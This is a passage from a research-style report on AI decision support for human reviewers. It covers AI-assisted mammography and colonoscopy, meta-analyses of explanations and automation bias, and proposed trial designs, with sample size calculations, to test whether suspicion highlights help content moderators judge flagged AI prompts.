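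The share of cancers found is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) with AI. This share rose significantly without any increase in false alarms, which the older software never achieved. However, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers it a good sign that most were small but invasive.

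MASAI can't show how much the marks contributed, because it tested them together with the risk scores. The scores could have helped by sending the most suspicious mammograms to two radiologists. A moderation company could similarly send its hardest flags to two moderators without highlighting any words.

### Boxes around polyps

Trials of colonoscopy software come closer to testing marks alone. During a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera back through the bowel to look for polyps, and the software marks suspected ones on the live video. The system tested in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows a blue box on a second monitor and plays a sound to draw attention to it. The main measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into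 cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases. Doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with polyp-detection software and 36.7% without it. With the software, they also took about half a minute longer per examination and removed almost two extra harmless polyps per ten examinations. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials, also found that several systems raised detection rates. Doctors in these trials knew when the software was on, so some of the gain may come from trying harder.

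The software helps mostly with small polyps. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) found a modest gain for polyps of 5 millimetres or less and almost none for larger ones. The gain for small polyps varied a lot between trials. For advanced growths, which are the most likely to become cancer, Soleymanjahi and colleagues found a detection rate of 12.7% with the software and 11.5% without it.

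The software helped less experienced doctors more in a trial by Hsu and colleagues, which included 1,356 people at four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high detection rates. The overall detection rate was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies, the rate was 58.0% with the software and 47.9% without it. The gain for more experienced doctors was smaller and not significant.

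Results in everyday practice have been less consistent. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial in her own unit at Stanford. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep the software.

### Skill after routine use

Marks might also make doctors worse at working without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using polyp-marking software only on some days. In colonoscopies done without the software, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before it arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

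*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period when they used such software. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian figures in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

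| | Before the software | With the software | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result calls for caution because the detection rate with the software was also lower than before the software arrived, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. If doctors had only become worse at working unaided, they should have done at least as well with the software as they had before, unless it made up for only part of the lost skill. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

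One specific reason to suspect this is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou points out that they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Rushed doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

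In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore come from a habit of relying on the box, which fades once doctors stop using the software. But the Norwegian data don't rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

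Moderators with highlights would usually be in the same position as the Polish doctors, since some items would have clear highlights and others would have few or none. No study has measured whether moderators get worse at reading items with few or no highlights.

### A polyp and a sentence

A doctor steering the camera can easily miss a polyp a few millimetres wide as it crosses the screen. When a box appears around it, the doctor can stop and look more closely, and a false alarm takes up only a few seconds. In the Taiwanese trial, the share of patients who had harmless polyps removed was about the same with the software (4.6%) as without it (4.1%), which suggests that those doctors could usually tell when the box was wrong. A doctor who remains unsure can remove the polyp and send it to a laboratory, which can tell from its tissue alone whether it is an adenoma.

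In the landlord prompt, a moderator finds within seconds the question about a plant that a coroner would overlook. Colouring it red is about as useful as putting a box around a large polyp, which a doctor would see anyway. The hard part is deciding what the user intends, which no laboratory can test the way it can test a polyp.

The long prompt of chemistry notes is much more like a bowel with a small polyp, because a moderator could easily skim past its one harmful request but would easily recognise it once they noticed it. Items like this are where highlights are most likely to help moderators as much as boxes help doctors.

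Even there, the doctor has an advantage over the moderator, because the camera has to travel back through the whole bowel and so shows the unmarked stretches too. A moderator can go straight from the red sentence to a decision. But doctors may not look at the unmarked stretches very carefully. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study of colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when the software was on.

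## Pooled studies of explanations and over-reliance

Nothing in a short beer review is as easy to miss as a polyp, so highlighting its words saves little searching and mainly affects whether the reader believes the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in 1,626 crowdworkers across three tasks. One group judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, a second did the same for book reviews, and a third answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

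The researchers chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and a confidence score. For reviews, some people also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as counting most towards the AI's answer. Highlighting can't easily show a flaw in an argument, so the law questions came with a written justification of up to two sentences instead.

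On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than people alone or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlights added. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. But on the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

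Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, highlights raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. One participant stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong. Moderators who never find out whether their decisions were right can't learn this way.

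The AI's confidence score was also unusually useful. For each kind of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who followed the AI on the other 25 would have been right on 24 and could have focused on the doubtful ones, so highlights could add little. A detector's score may be a poorer guide for moderators, because a single alarming keyword can produce a high-confidence false flag.

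### What the reviews compare

Most pooled studies compare people with AI help to people without it. Moderators already know that the detector flagged each item in their queue, so the useful comparison is between the detector's verdict with highlights and the same verdict without them.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care. It estimated that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no aid. The increase is relative, so if unaided doctors got 20% of such cases wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25% wrong. The review covers decision aids in general and does not isolate the effect of explanations or highlighted text.

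The other reviews use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled nine papers. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27. Both included only experiments in which each person worked in a single condition, and both measured accuracy on classification tasks.

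Two broader reviews examine whether people and AI do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 suitable papers.

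| Review | Effects pooled | Compared with | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | AI advice without explanation | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 68 | AI advice without explanation | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | 33 | Person alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | 38 | Person alone | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | Person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
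| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 | Person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | Person or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 | Person or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only the first two rows matter for highlights, and both effects are tiny. In the beer experiment, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points, so a g of 0.09 would be a gain of about half a point. Even that may be too high, because g was 0.05 and not significant in the studies Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The much larger effects in the next four rows must come mostly from the AI's answers.

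Very little of this evidence is about highlighted text. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, and everyone with AI help in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues saw a confidence score, so that experiment had no group that received AI advice without an explanation. That left one text experiment among the 11 comparisons, the toxicity study by Carton and colleagues. None of the three kinds of highlight it tested changed accuracy by as much as one point.

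Haag's closest category to token-level highlights is feature attribution, which includes highlighted words but also image heatmaps and charts of the factors behind a prediction. Its g was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). The figures for similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) were lower, but the three types did not differ significantly.

In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, 96 of the 370 effects came from text tasks, and 142 came from experiments with explanations. The review doesn't give a separate result for text tasks with explanations. The gain over people alone was g = 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. In *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

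The newer result is not strong evidence for highlights. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also excluded simple classifiers, which produced many of the highlights that researchers have tested. A chatbot's explanation, unlike a highlight, can contain the steps of a solution. Haag's comparison is more relevant because it isolates what explanations add to AI advice.

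The negative effects in the last two rows raise the question of whether a person should be involved at all. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI alone did better than the person alone, the two together did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person alone did better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). The review gives two examples from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a moderator's knowledge of the policy may matter more than the design of the highlights.

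### How an average can hide harm

Highlights could be harmful even if their average effect on accuracy is small. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI judged 42 correctly and eight incorrectly. Suppose highlights lead someone to accept one more correct answer and one more wrong one. The person's accuracy stays the same, but their acceptance rate rises by 2.4 percentage points for correct answers and 12.5 points for wrong ones.

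More generally, if acceptance rises by *a* on correct advice and by *b* on wrong advice, and a share *p* of the advice is correct, accuracy on a yes-or-no task changes by

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

If highlights only persuade, *a* and *b* may both equal some amount *x*, and the change in accuracy is *x*(2*p* − 1). Highlights that raise acceptance by 10 points, whether the AI is right or wrong, would then leave accuracy unchanged when the AI is right half the time. Accuracy would rise by 7.4 points with an AI that is right 87% of the time, and fall by 9.1 points in a queue where only 4.5% of flags are correct.

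A pooled average therefore depends partly on how accurate an AI the researchers chose. More experiments make the average more precise, but they don't make it apply to a particular company's queue. Haag's review pools only overall accuracy and has no measure of reliance, so it can't distinguish between explanations improving people's judgement and persuading them to follow the AI.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images, then saw a heatmap and the AI's verdict, and could change their answer. Students' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall, but this average covers a rise of 13.0 points when the AI was right and a fall of 9.6 when it was wrong. These figures combine the effects of the heatmap and the verdict, so they don't show which of the two misled the students.

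Wrong advice can also be either a missed warning or a false alert, and an average can hide the difference between their effects. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Compared with no software, failures to warn increased missed errors by 28.7%, while false alerts increased errors of commission by 56.9%. A false highlight is much more like a false alert than a missed warning.

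The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and wrong AI advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, though people accepted it less often than correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

### When an explanation costs less than the task

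The main evidence that explanations don't always increase over-reliance comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an explanation drawn as a path through the maze reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. Another of their experiments estimated the monetary value of the effort that AI help can save.

Participants could give up some of their pay for AI help. They did so for help with harder tasks and for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. They also placed a high value on the combinations of task and explanation that had reduced over-reliance most in the earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

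This account fits the results from Bansal and colleagues fairly well. People took only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could not make checking much faster. A law question took about a minute, but the written justification gave people more to read, and they still had to work through the reasoning themselves. Of the participants judging reviews, 17% said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, compared with 2% of those answering law questions.

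Among the review readers, 27% for beer and 32% for books said the highlights had helped them read faster. But highlights that speed up reading don't necessarily make the AI's answer easier to check. In one book review that the AI wrongly classified as positive, the highlight was on the most positive sentence, and the reader would have needed the negative one to see the mistake.

Haag's small average may therefore combine tasks where explanations make checking much easier with many where they don't. The review didn't group experiments by how much effort checking took, so its results can't show whether this is true.

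### Remedies and what they cost

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is.

A company could ask moderators to decide before they see the AI's suggestion, or show the AI's explanation only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls such features cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting an answer. In its experiment, people chose healthier ingredients for meals, and these features reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. A company might therefore get complaints from the whole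 team, even though much of the improvement came from only some moderators.

Deciding first doesn't eliminate over-reliance. The X-ray participants had already given their own answers, and wrong AI feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points on average. Deciding first can also cause under-reliance, since people in the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues usually kept their first answer even when the AI disagreed and was right. Moderators also can't make a fully independent first decision in a queue that holds only flagged items, because they know before reading each item that the detector flagged it.

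The biggest drawback is time. Bansal and colleagues point out that if people solve the task before seeing the AI's advice, the advice may no longer speed them up. Showing highlights on request would take less time, since moderators could ask for them on long prompts and skip them on short posts. But few people asked for the marks in Kunar's mammography experiment. Both remedies were tested on meals or medical images, so the results are only indirect evidence about highlighted text.

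Bansal and colleagues tested text highlights that showed evidence for both sides, with words supporting "positive" in one colour and words supporting "negative" in another. In a pilot study, these highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers, presumably because people who might have stopped at a positive first sentence now noticed the negative ending. But they also lost some of the benefit on correct answers. In the main experiment, overall accuracy with two-sided highlights was not significantly different from accuracy with one-sided highlights.

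Bansal and colleagues then tried an adaptive version, which highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, as the researchers had hoped, but overall accuracy did not improve. Suspecting that the AI is wrong doesn't tell a person the right answer. In content moderation, this version might also omit the second colour where it would help most. If the detector gives the landlord prompt a very high score because of "poisons", the tool would not highlight "In my novel".

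Another option is to highlight fewer words. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which people saw only the parts of the AI's explanation that matched their own reasons for deciding. They agreed with the AI more often and over-relied on it less. A moderation tool could learn which words moderators consider relevant under the policy and highlight only those, leaving out words such as "overlook" in the landlord prompt. But this could hide the strange highlights that expose a bad detector. For example, "ignore" in the prompt about the neighbour's flat would not be highlighted, even though it caused the flag.

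Studies have also tested training with feedback on highlighted text, but they have not isolated its effect. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, everyone received feedback after each decision, and highlights still made people accept more wrong answers about beer. There was no group without feedback, so we can't tell whether the effect would have been worse without it. Lai, Liu and Tan also trained people before showing them highlighted hotel reviews, but the training never included examples of the model making a mistake.

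In a doctoral thesis on automation bias, Goddard cites research in which training made people more likely to verify an automatic system. But the thesis also suggests that training could backfire. After people had seen an aid make errors, explaining why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust. Moderators who learn that a detector overreacts to "kill" may likewise feel that they understand it and check its other flags less.

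Warnings and accountability are less burdensome ways to reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* describes flight simulations in which people did better after learning about the bias and being urged to verify the system. Holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias. Crews were as prone to it as individuals, so a second moderator may not catch many mistakes if both see the same red words.

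Holding moderators accountable would be harder than holding pilots accountable in a simulator, where the researchers know the right answer. A company would have to audit a sample of moderators' decisions against its written policy. Judging moderators instead by how often they agreed with the detector would give them a reason to over-rely on it.

Some companies could avoid giving advice on the hardest items. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues describes an image-sorting system that classified a picture itself when its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The drawback for moderation is that no person would review the items the detector handled itself, including any false flags it made with high confidence.

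## Study designs that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have compared trained moderators' decisions on the same flagged AI prompts with and without suspicion highlights. A company with a few hundred moderators could run such an experiment, and other studies have already tried most parts of the design.

### Five versions of the screen

In the proposed trial, researchers randomly assign trained moderators to five groups. Everyone judges prompts and AI answers under the same written policy, and only the screen differs. The first group sees the text alone. The second also sees the detector's flag, with a label such as "violence". The third sees the flag and real highlights on the words that raised the detector's score. The fourth sees the same screen as the third, but with the same amount of red moved to random words. The fifth sees the flag and tagged spans, which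 mark the same words as the real highlights and name the policy rule that each may break. Leave-one-out is a sensible way to choose the words for the real highlights, since it did best when Lek and colleagues rewrote unsafe prompts.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Flag against text only | The influence of the detector's verdict |
| Real highlights against flag | The full effect of adding highlights |
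| Random highlights against flag | The effect of colour alone |
| Real against random highlights | The value of marking the right words |
| Tagged spans against real highlights | The value of naming the rule |

For a company, the most important comparison is between real highlights and the flag alone. Calabrese and colleagues did not compare real highlights with tagged spans, and that comparison works only if the tags and the highlights mark the same words.

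*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes a similar experiment on reporting illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some participants had no AI help, while the others got correct help on one post and help with a deliberate error on another. A study of highlights could likewise keep each moderator on one version of the screen throughout and include both correct and false flags, but each moderator with highlights would need to see far more than one false flag.

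### Fixing the answers first

Before the trial, three policy experts should judge every item without knowing whether the detector flagged it or which words it marked. They should see the whole conversation, apply the same version of the policy, and underline the words they based their decision on.

Existing labels are not accurate enough for choosing false flags. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 prompts, 900 of them correctly, and the existing labels are wrong 3% of the time. Then 97 of the 100 real false flags would be labeled harmless, but so would 27 of the 900 violations. So 27 of the 124 apparent false flags, or 22%, would really be violations, and a moderator who correctly upheld them would be marked wrong. Carton and colleagues collected new ratings for every comment partly because they had the same worry about their sample.

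Experts will disagree on some items. *Venire* (Koshy and Choi, 2024) describes a tool that predicts which Reddit cases moderators are likely to disagree about and sends those cases to several people. Researchers could use a similar tool to find prompts that need a larger panel. They could exclude items on which the panel stays divided from the main analysis, but should include them in a second analysis because real queues contain hard cases.

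### Sorting the items

Researchers can use the underlined words to sort flagged items by whether the flag is right and whether the highlights cover the words that decide the case. The table uses examples from earlier sections and assumes that the landlord prompt really comes from a novelist.

| | Highlights reach the decisive words | Highlights miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Red on the request for a poisonous gas in the long chemistry notes | Red on "toxic" and "chlorine" in the notes, but not on the request |
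| False flag | Red on "kill" and "child" in the Linux question | Red on "poisons" in the landlord prompt, but not on "In my novel" |

If highlights make checking easier, moderators should decide correctly more often on both kinds of item in the middle column. If highlights only persuade moderators that a flag is right, moderators should uphold more flags in every column, including the false ones.

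"Reach" needs a strict definition. A reasonable rule is that a tool must colour at least part of every phrase the panel underlined red, and no more than a fifth of a long text. Without that limit, a tool could pass by colouring nearly everything. A display based on the token scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* might do this with an answer that turns unsafe early on.

The trial needs a separate category for violations that have no decisive words, such as the message about the daughter who walks home past the canal, and for long conversations where the danger appears only when someone reads many messages together. It also needs violations that the detector missed, because moderators who are used to red highlights may treat text without them as safe.

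| Items for one moderator | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct flags, highlights reach the decisive words | 300 |
| Correct flags, highlights miss them | 30 |
| Correct flags, no decisive words | 30 |
| False flags, highlights reach the decisive words | 20 |
| False flags, highlights miss them | 20 |
| Violations without a flag | 30 |
| Harmless items without a flag | 70 |

Each category should include both long conversations and short prompts. At a minute per item, the 500 items would take just over eight hours, which a moderator could spread over several days. The software should draw each moderator's items from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on 40 particular false flags.

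### Weighing the mistakes

The main outcome is the cost of a moderator's mistakes on flagged items:

cost = *w* × (false flags upheld) + (violations cleared),

where *w* is how many times worse it is to uphold a false flag than to clear a violation. Suppose moderators who see only the flag uphold 12 of their 40 false flags and clear 36 of their 360 violations, while those with highlights uphold 10 and clear 40. If both mistakes are equally bad, the costs are 48 and 50, so highlights do slight harm. If *w* is 4, the costs are 84 and 80, and highlights help. The result changes direction at *w* = 2, so the company has to choose *w* before it sees the data.

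Moderators should also know how much weight each kind of error carries. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. That information includes how the researchers will score each choice and what the participant could expect before seeing the item. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions. Without this information, one moderator may try to avoid wrongful bans while another tries to catch every threat, and neither is making a mistake by their own standards.

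In practice, moderators may not know how often their detector is wrong, and telling them the error rate could make them more careful than usual. A practice set with the answers revealed would give them a sense of the rate more naturally.

Secondary outcomes should include time, sensitivity (d'), response bias (c) and confidence. Moderators' speeds vary so much that the analysis has to account for it. On plain posts, the fastest Snapchat moderator averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. Calabrese and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each moderator a separate baseline and adjusted for post length. They also discarded the first 20 posts in each setting, when moderators were still getting used to the screen.

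Confidence matters because a moderator who is sure of a wrong decision won't ask for a second opinion. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Moderators in the trial should similarly be able to escalate a case, so that reluctant guesses aren't recorded as firm decisions.

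### How much better moderators could do

A score of 82% means little unless we know the highest score possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses, for each item, between a person's unaided judgement and the AI's advice.

In an invented set of 100 flagged prompts, 80 are violations. Working from the text alone, moderators uphold 66 of the violations and clear 14 of the 20 false flags, so they make 80 correct decisions. Upholding every flag would also give 80. The baseline is the best result from always following either the moderators or the detector, which here is 80.

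The detector flags the 28 prompts that moderators would clear, and half of these are violations. Suppose 12 of the 28 are long prompts, including ten violations, and 16 are short prompts, including four violations. An ideal decision-maker who knew this pattern would follow the detector on the long prompts and the moderators on the short ones. Adding the 66 correct decisions on the other prompts gives a benchmark of 66 + 10 + 12 = 88 correct decisions. Better use of the flags could therefore gain at most eight points.

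Now suppose that moderators with highlights follow the detector on 20 of the 28 disputed prompts and make 82 correct decisions overall. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 20 times would choose the 12 long prompts and eight of the short ones, and would get 84 right on average. The framework divides the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (88 − 84) ÷ 8 = 50%

discrimination loss = (84 − 82) ÷ 8 = 25%

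So the moderators lose half the possible gain by following the detector too often and a quarter by following it on the wrong prompts (discrimination loss). A warning might correct their excessive trust. Highlights should mainly reduce discrimination loss, by helping moderators see which flags to trust.

In the trial, the text-only group would supply the unaided judgements. These moderators would be different people from those who see the highlights, so the results would describe groups of moderators, not individuals. The benchmark also needs care when the items are text, because every prompt is unique and a computer could score perfectly by memorising the answer to each one. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar items and checking the patterns on held-out data.

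Their reanalyses of older experiments show why it is useful to separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. On the law questions that Bansal and colleagues used, people relied on the AI more than they should have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Misjudging which answers to accept hurt it much more. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, people who decided before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking moderators to decide first might therefore make them trust the detector less without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

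Researchers can also use the framework to identify a poor experiment. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of the two hardly beat the AI alone. The proposed trial should therefore start with a pilot without highlights, as Guo and colleagues recommend in their 2025 paper on explanations, to check that moderators make enough mistakes for highlights to reduce.

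The pilot can also test the highlights before any moderator sees them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much a piece of information could add to decisions that people already make. Researchers could use this method to check whether the position of the red words helps predict the panel's answer beyond what moderators' unaided decisions already predict. A low value would be a bad sign but not proof of failure, because highlights can also draw a moderator's attention to a passage they would have skipped.

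### How many moderators the trial needs

Suppose moderators who see only the flag uphold 30% of false flags, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of decisions per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but stricter moderators uphold more false flags, so 40 decisions from one person contain less information than 40 from 40 people. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are. At a value of 0.05, moderators' individual rates would typically differ from the 30% average by about ten points.

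*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC = 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95,

where *m* is the number of false flags per moderator and ICC is the intraclass correlation. Each group therefore needs about 3,680 decisions on false flags, or 92 moderators, and the five groups need 460. If 10% of flags are false, each moderator has to judge 400 flagged items to meet 40 false ones.

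The correlation is the least certain input to this calculation. The same guide gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Neither range is based on moderators, so the pilot should estimate the correlation for them.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Moderators per group |
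|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 92 |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | 153 |
| 0.20 | 8.80 | 275 |

Giving each moderator more work reduces the required group size only a little. With a correlation of 0.05, doubling the false flags to 80 per person lowers it from 92 moderators to 77, and no amount of extra work could bring it below about 62.

These figures are for one comparison, which should be real highlights against the flag alone. Testing all five comparisons with a simple correction for multiple tests would take about 137 moderators per group. With 92 per group, the trial could also detect whether the effect of highlights on false flags changes by at least about six percentage points when they include the decisive words.

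The calculation also covers only upheld false flags, the rarer of the two mistakes in the cost formula. To cover the full cost, researchers would have to simulate the trial many times with data from the pilot. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* also suggests simulation for rare outcomes and small samples.

### Enough errors or realistic errors

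Including more false flags is the quickest way to reduce the workload. If half the flags were false, a moderator would need to review only 80 items, rather than 400, to see 40 false flags. Carton and colleagues included errors at about this rate, while 10% of the posts used by Calabrese and colleagues were harmless.

But more errors could change how moderators treat the detector. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways an experiment's design might affect people's willingness to follow a tool. They assume that people follow it more if it advises them on a larger share of cases, and less if it raises more alarms than they can handle or if they see it make many mistakes. These assumptions are drawn from psychology and economics, not measured in moderation work. If they hold, moderators in a trial with many detector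 errors would distrust the flags and check them closely, so highlights would look safer in the trial than they are in a queue where the detector is nearly always right.

Moderators can notice errors even when the error rate is fairly low. In the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, the researchers tried to edit out trivial errors because they feared these would make moderators ignore the explanations, but moderators still criticised the mistakes they spotted.

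A good compromise would be to run the main trial with 10% false flags and a smaller trial with 50%. The smaller trial would compare only two conditions, the flag alone and the flag with real highlights. If the effect of highlights differed between the trials, a company would need an estimate from a queue like its own. Both trials should use the detector's real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.

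### Letting moderators try both screens

A crossover trial would need fewer moderators. Each would work through one block of items with the flag alone and another with highlights, in random order, so that lasting differences in strictness between moderators cancel out.

The saving depends on how stable those differences are. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, distinguish the correlation within one period, ρ, from the correlation between periods, η. With *m* false flags per block, the design effect becomes

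1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η.

If ρ is 0.05 and η is 0.04, this equals 1.35, and comparing the two screens would take 42 moderators instead of 184. Each of the 42 would have to judge 800 flagged items. If moderators' leanings in one block did not predict their leanings in the next, η would be 0 and the trial would need 92 moderators, who would make as many decisions in total as the 184. Arnup and colleagues cite a review in which only 10% of sample-size calculations for such trials properly accounted for both grouping and crossover.

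The main danger is that moderators carry habits from one block to the next. Someone who has seen "kill" in red on dozens of harmless prompts will still remember it after the highlights disappear, and a moderator who has worked with random highlights may ignore the real ones. The crossover is therefore best for comparing the flag alone with real highlights, while each of the other screens should be tested on a separate group. Researchers should also report whether the effect depended on the order, since *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends considering such carryover.

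### Months in a live queue

A few days of testing can't show what happens once highlights become routine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

The obvious live test would show highlights on a random half of the flags. Raji and Liu discuss a similar court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk score only on even-numbered cases. They point out that a person who sees scores on only some cases may ignore them altogether to treat everyone consistently. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of showing scores on every case.

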